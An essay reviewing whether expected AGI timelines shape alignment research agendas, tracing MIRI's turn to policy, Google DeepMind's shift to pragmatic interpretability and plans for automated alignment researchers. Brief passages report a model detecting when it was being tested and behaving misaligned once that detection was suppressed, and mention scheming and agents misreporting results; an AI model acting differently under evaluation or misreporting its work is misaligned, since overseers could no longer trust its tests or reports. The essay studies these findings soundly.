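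Paul Christiano's 2016 case for prosaic alignment depends on how AGI is built rather than when. He argued that developers might reach AGI with existing kinds of machine learning, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He concluded that researchers should try to align such systems even if they were unsure that AGI would be built that way, because existing methods gave them a definite problem to work on. An early transition makes familiar methods more likely, but the argument applies equally well to a late transition that uses them. Christiano and Kosoy could agree on a date and still choose different work, because Kosoy wants a theory that would also cover algorithms nobody has invented.

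Benson-Tilsen's reasons depend most on time. He thinks that nobody has a good idea for aligning AGI and that everyone will die if it comes within five years. He adds that this doesn't make an early date less likely, but that people who can't help in that time should work on slower projects. His very long timeline leads him to the practical project of getting more intelligent people, who might solve alignment where the current researchers fail. If they can, he thinks having them a year sooner would be worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year.

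### Expecting slow change and planning for it in detail

Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out a research agenda with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a non-profit organisation called STABL and places it on a chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. The three researchers want more people to take both seriously.

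Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people who believe in superintelligence say that it will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that the slow part is the clinical trials, which take years, and often stop there. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask how to speed up drug testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

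On this account, people who expect the fastest change talk about how good the outcome will be, while those who expect slower change talk about regulators and trials. Construal-level theory predicts the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues are describing people they disagree with, so this is hardly neutral evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Someone who lists every step between a promising molecule and a cured patient will probably conclude that the cure is further off. Thinking about the details would then cause the long timeline rather than result from it.

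Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as only one of many defences that society needs, and think resilience is the most neglected. This is because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case aligning one company's model does little to stop a criminal who uses another. This claim is about how AI will spread, and would matter as much in 2029 as in 2046.

It is also unclear whether their timeline is long. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but organisations and society to change slowly. If the relevant date is the arrival of a capable system, they might belong in the top row of the table, where they would support the hypothesis. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of faster change. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

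People whose timelines differ by decades can still agree on concrete measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan joined Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project in opposing AI that controls critical systems on its own or improves itself without monitoring. Both sides also wanted developers to be more open, independent auditors to check them, and governments to be able to follow what AI companies are doing. Because the article covers only common ground, it doesn't show how much the two sides disagree overall.

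### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Distance in time usually comes with other differences. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone examined how people use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for research on AI and society. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they separate four things that the labels combine:

- how advanced the AI system is
- how far ahead its effects lie
- how certain and well understood the problem is
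- how extreme the consequences could be

One guide to careers in AI policy used different criteria for near-term and long-term issues. An issue was near-term if society was already dealing with it, and long-term if it would arise mainly with much more advanced AI.

Of the four, certainty is the most troublesome for the hypothesis. The usual near-term examples, such as biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, are specific and fairly well understood, so people can discuss them concretely. A survey that found concrete thinking among people concerned with near-term AI might therefore have measured how much they knew.

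Some disputes that seem to be about when advanced AI will arrive are more about whether it is worth working on the risks yet. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men disagreed less about timing than about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk already. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, to argue that nobody could work productively on such a distant problem.

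Moral views can also shape research agendas. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably study AI's effects on social justice whatever their timeline. Some problems are also neither purely near-term nor purely long-term. For example, algorithms already in use could create inequalities that last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such problems because neither label fits them.

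The labels have become even less useful since 2020, when advanced AI counted as long-term almost by definition. Demski now expects it within a few years. Compared with Kapoor and colleagues, Demski is concerned with more advanced systems, a less well understood problem and a more extreme outcome. Their agendas would differ for those reasons even if they all expected the transition in the same year.

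### Taste, colleagues and funding

A person's work may also come before their forecast. Kosoy had always liked maths, and she enjoyed some papers on mathematical models of general AI that she came across by chance. She concluded only later that such AI would be dangerous. She also says her strengths are in maths, not policy. Her interest in theory may have come before her timeline as well.

Someone with that taste might be inclined to believe forecasts that leave time for theory. But theorists can also accept a short timeline and justify their work with Nesov's argument that early AI systems could continue unfinished research. One reader of Nesov asked whether this was motivated reasoning by people already invested in theory. The reader guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, and worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI systems that inherited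 it. Whether or not the suspicion is fair, a bias toward theory can lead people to accept arguments like Nesov's instead of a late forecast, which could be one reason why theorists such as Demski have short timelines.

People have made a similar accusation against those who expect AGI soon. In 2019, LessWrong contributors argued over whether short timelines were partly a scam. The accuser pointed out that early dates attract money, and that some people kept the reasons for their short timelines secret, so nobody could check them. The Human Brain Project served as a warning. In 2009 its founder predicted it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and it won more than a billion euros in funding, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure.

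One critic replied that most people they knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that one could easily think of biases towards late dates too. Another participant thought that non-profits and academics had even stronger incentives than businesses. Both sides could name plausible motives, but neither had data on whether anyone's forecast had changed with their funding.

A commenter in the same dispute often heard people dismiss long-term proposals because "timelines are short", but noticed that the same people seldom had ten-year plans. According to the commenter, they planned two years ahead at most, and short timelines gave them an excuse not to learn to plan further. If that is right, the habit of short-term planning comes first and short timelines are used to justify it. A survey would find a correlation between short timelines and quick, practical projects whether the timelines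 caused the choice of projects or only justified it.

There is better evidence that colleagues influence forecasts, since Demski reports it from experience. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* adds that the people Benson-Tilsen had discussed timelines with were heavily selected, and that many people in the field seem to defer to one another. He also suspects that they confuse the belief that AGI will come soon with a shared motivation to prevent disaster. If so, a newcomer who doubts that AGI will come soon may seem uncommitted to preventing disaster. An engineer who joins a monitoring team could easily adopt its forecast within a few months.

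Funding could produce the same pattern without changing anybody's mind. Suppose every funder believes there is an 80% chance that AGI will come within ten years, and the best way to spend their combined money would be to give a fifth of it to slower projects. If they all rank projects the same way and each funds only those at the top, the slower projects get nothing. Benson-Tilsen thinks something like this is happening, and that researchers stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them. Short timelines and quick projects would then appear together across the field, even if many people in it would rather do something else.

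A training programme could test whether people's research influences their timelines by randomly assigning willing students to a theory group or an experimental group and asking for their forecasts before and after. If the theory students' dates moved later and the experimenters' dates moved earlier, the group assignment would be influencing the forecasts. Students might be adopting their colleagues' views, or abstract thinking might make transformative AI seem further away, as construal-level theory predicts. A third group that did theory alongside people with short timelines would help to separate these two explanations.

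## How agendas changed as forecasts shortened

Most people's timelines shortened between 2020 and 2025, which allows a test, though not a randomised one, of whether expected dates shape alignment agendas. If they do, organisations should have changed their work over those years and mentioned the expected date in the reasons they published at the time.

### Forecasts fell, rose and fell again

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has one of the longest public records. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five in four years. The question defines AGI poorly, because a system needs robotic skills to qualify but doesn't need to be able to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI. But other groups' forecasts moved in the same direction. Published AI researchers surveyed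 in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and those surveyed in 2023 gave 2047.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines changed too, as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has described. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long" timelines did not expect it in the next 30. Toner recalls that in 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10%. By the time she published *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), forecasts from industry leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from three to twenty years. One reader objected that this was true mainly in tech circles, citing a roomful of computational physicists who had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs.

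Today's long timelines therefore overlap with the short ones of 2016. Someone who thought in 2016 that advanced AI was fifteen years away expected to have as long to prepare as someone who thinks so now, but had no capable models to experiment on. Their agendas should be similar if the expected time remaining determines what people work on, and different if Hubinger is right that theory was the best option when there were no such models.

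Forecasts also shortened unevenly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same event. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again.

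The reversal added only one year to the expected wait for AGI. Metaculus's median forecast moved from 2031 in February 2025 to 2033 in February 2026, so the wait grew from six years to seven.

Some of these shifts may reflect changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

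Construal-level theory predicts only a small effect from shorter forecasts. If psychological distance grows logarithmically with time, going from 50 years to five is about two-fifths of the step that the large replication tested, so the expected effect is about 0.03. The closer deadline and the improving technology could have had much larger effects, and 2025 helps to separate the two because models kept improving while many forecasts lengthened.

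### MIRI: from theory to politics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed course several times, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. This reversal, its most dramatic, came from a changed belief about values, and the update's account of it mentions no forecast.

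MIRI began to concentrate on agent foundations in 2013 and, in 2017, on research that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the engineering effort had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Forecasters on Metaculus had still put AGI about 50 years away that year, though MIRI's own forecasts were probably shorter.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and gained some hope that governments would stop AI development. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few new ideas or none. Policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had expected. For example, the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability of doom.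 MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the goal as an international agreement to halt frontier development "for a very long time".

MIRI therefore names time as a cause, but whether there is enough time depends on both when AGI will come and how long alignment will take. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years to AGI. One reader of the strategy update thought that foundational research might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches. This reader assumed about as much time as MIRI did but disagreed about how hard the problem was, and so wanted more people doing theory.

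MIRI's view of what alignment requires seems to have changed little. In 2021 and 2022 it was already arguing that the field understood far less than it needed to and that most researchers avoided the core difficulties. But its view of what people must do to survive did change. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, says that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will be enough. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 calls extinction "extremely likely" without an international effort to suspend the research. A shutdown would give people more time for alignment work but would not remove the need for it.

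Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. This is a claim about what alignment requires, and whether it is true doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

MIRI's 2023 decision to pursue policy work also fits poorly with construal-level theory, which predicts that people facing a near event will prefer a likely small gain to an unlikely large one. MIRI thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI with much the same information about timelines, disagreed and favoured the more feasible option. Thiergart preferred technical research that would help regulators set safety standards, and expected more from influencing the AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

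### Google DeepMind: from full understanding to useful tools

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which works on reverse-engineering neural networks, had two main goals. It wanted to study the basic science of sparse autoencoders and to apply them to larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand.

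Within a year the team had lost much of its enthusiasm. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one property from the model's internal activity.

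The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team find flaws in its own data set, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. These results and similar ones from other groups led the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and they would have been just as disappointing if the median forecast had been 2046.

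By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) advises researchers to pick a problem that matters for AGI and measure their progress on a related task with today's models.

Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this detection. When they subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They only partly understood the model's internal workings, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

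The team thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years that it particularly values work that would pay off by then. But it says quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers easily fool themselves without it. It gives two other reasons for changing its agenda: ambitious work had been disappointing, and models had become more interesting. For example, researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently in tests, but had hardly seen any before 2025.

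The timing also suggests that shorter forecasts were not the main cause. The team turned away from ambitious work in 2025, when most forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their dates were moving them later. But the team may have been reacting late to the earlier shortening of forecasts, or its members' own forecasts may have moved differently.

Unlike MIRI, the team changed its view of what is required, and now thinks AGI can go well without near-complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers were too great. People have an obvious motive to decide that what they can't do is unnecessary. The Sonnet case is fairly good evidence that partial understanding can repair a broken test, but much weaker evidence that it would be enough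 to trust a far more capable system.

### The case for staying ambitious

Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements to a program and guessing. It would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

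Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons might stop working without warning. DeepMind's team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will look fairly similar to today's. The two sides disagree partly because they picture different systems, which is the explanation based on known technology. Timelines matter indirectly, since DeepMind's team ties the resemblance to an early arrival, but Gao gives no date in this argument.

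Researchers have made some progress toward the ambitious goal, but it is limited. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they do this in new models built to be easy to understand. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

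One commenter's defence of the ambitious approach did depend on the expected date of AGI. The commenter thought AGI was plausibly more than a few years away, that AI could do much of the research, and that an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results in ten years.

In the discussion of DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment and only looks for ways to reduce the risk slightly. Ngo doubted that Newton or Darwin would have got far if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which could reduce the risk a lot even if nothing ever solves the problem outright. Ngo suspected that the attitude came from the growing influence on AI safety of effective altruism, a movement that tries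 to do the most good with limited resources. If so, the attitude would reflect who joined the field, regardless of when they expected transformative AI.

Quick feedback can also change which projects researchers continue. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge interpretability by its performance against simpler methods, they keep the work that beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

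A simple way to sort these reasons is to ask which would still hold if everyone expected AGI in twenty years.

| Reason given | If AGI were twenty years away |
| --- | --- |
| MIRI: technical work won't finish in time | Weaker, unless alignment takes even longer |
| MIRI: policymakers have become more receptive | Still holds |
| Google DeepMind: work that pays off in two to five years is especially valuable | Much weaker |
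| Smith and colleagues: sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler method | Still holds |
| Google DeepMind: today's models show behaviour worth studying | Still holds, though later models may differ more |
| Gao: AGI will differ from current models | Stronger |

### More people and better models

Two organisations are too few to represent the field. The yearly *Shallow review of technical AI safety* lists active agendas, and counting them by type would roughly measure how the field's work has changed. But a fall in theory's share would not show that anybody had changed their mind, because many people joined the field in the same years and could have lowered that share by working on other things. Wiblin reports that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

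The share of theorists in a field can fall even if none of them switches to experiments. Suppose a field starts with 20 people, half of them theorists, and 380 more join, of whom 5% are theorists. The number of theorists rises from 10 to 29, but their share falls from 50% to 7%. The newcomers may have chosen experiments because they expected AGI soon, or because capable models and paid jobs were available. DeepMind's team says that working at an AI company gives it access to frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. An independent researcher in 2016 had none of these, however soon they expected AGI.

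A research agenda can become more practical and still include work on values. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, includes several from mid-2026. Some are about Gemini's safety properties and how models behave when they suspect they are being tested, but one is about training models to have positive traits, and that requires someone to decide which traits count as positive.

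### Aligning the AI that does the rest

The clearest change is in who researchers think has to finish the work of alignment. They once mostly assumed that humans would have to work out how to align a superintelligence. Many now think it would be enough for humans to align AI systems that are good at research and have those systems do the rest.

In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that a team at OpenAI would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to align superintelligence. Part of their case was that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and they gave themselves four years. But the plan also depends on having AI that can do research before anyone has superintelligence, a condition that could be met in 2027 or 2045. The *AI 2040* plan still leaves much of the work to AI systems, even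 though it gives people ten more years.

The strongest evidence so far that AI agents can do alignment research comes from problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

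AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposed safety projects and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If it judged each pair once, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so it may have done little better than chance.

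These results seem to conflict with a preliminary finding, cited in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But that test used tasks with answers the testers could verify, while it may take years to learn whether a safety proposal works. Automated researchers may therefore make rapid progress on failures that people can already measure, but much slower progress on deciding what to measure.

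The same update suggests that alignment could affect timelines, since one of its forecasters thinks that AI's poor alignment and reasoning habits may become the main limit on automated coding. Companies can't leave research to agents that misreport their results. Someone who thinks alignment is hard might then reasonably expect a later transition. This would produce a correlation between timelines and views of alignment because views of alignment influence timelines.

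The main objection to this plan is that it postpones questions about values and makes the answers harder to check. Researchers can test whether an agent has made a model less sycophantic, but they have no comparable test for whether an AI system has given a good answer about whose interests should count when people disagree. The plan's defenders can reply that people don't have to settle such questions before handing over the research, as long as the AI is honest and people can still correct it.

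A participant in the discussion of DeepMind's approach thought the best way to make AI good at philosophy was to first study how philosophical reasoning works, and also said that humans are very bad at philosophy. Ngo replied that, if so, people should look for strategies that require less philosophy. Handing the questions to AI looks like such a strategy, but people would still need enough philosophical skill to recognise a bad answer.
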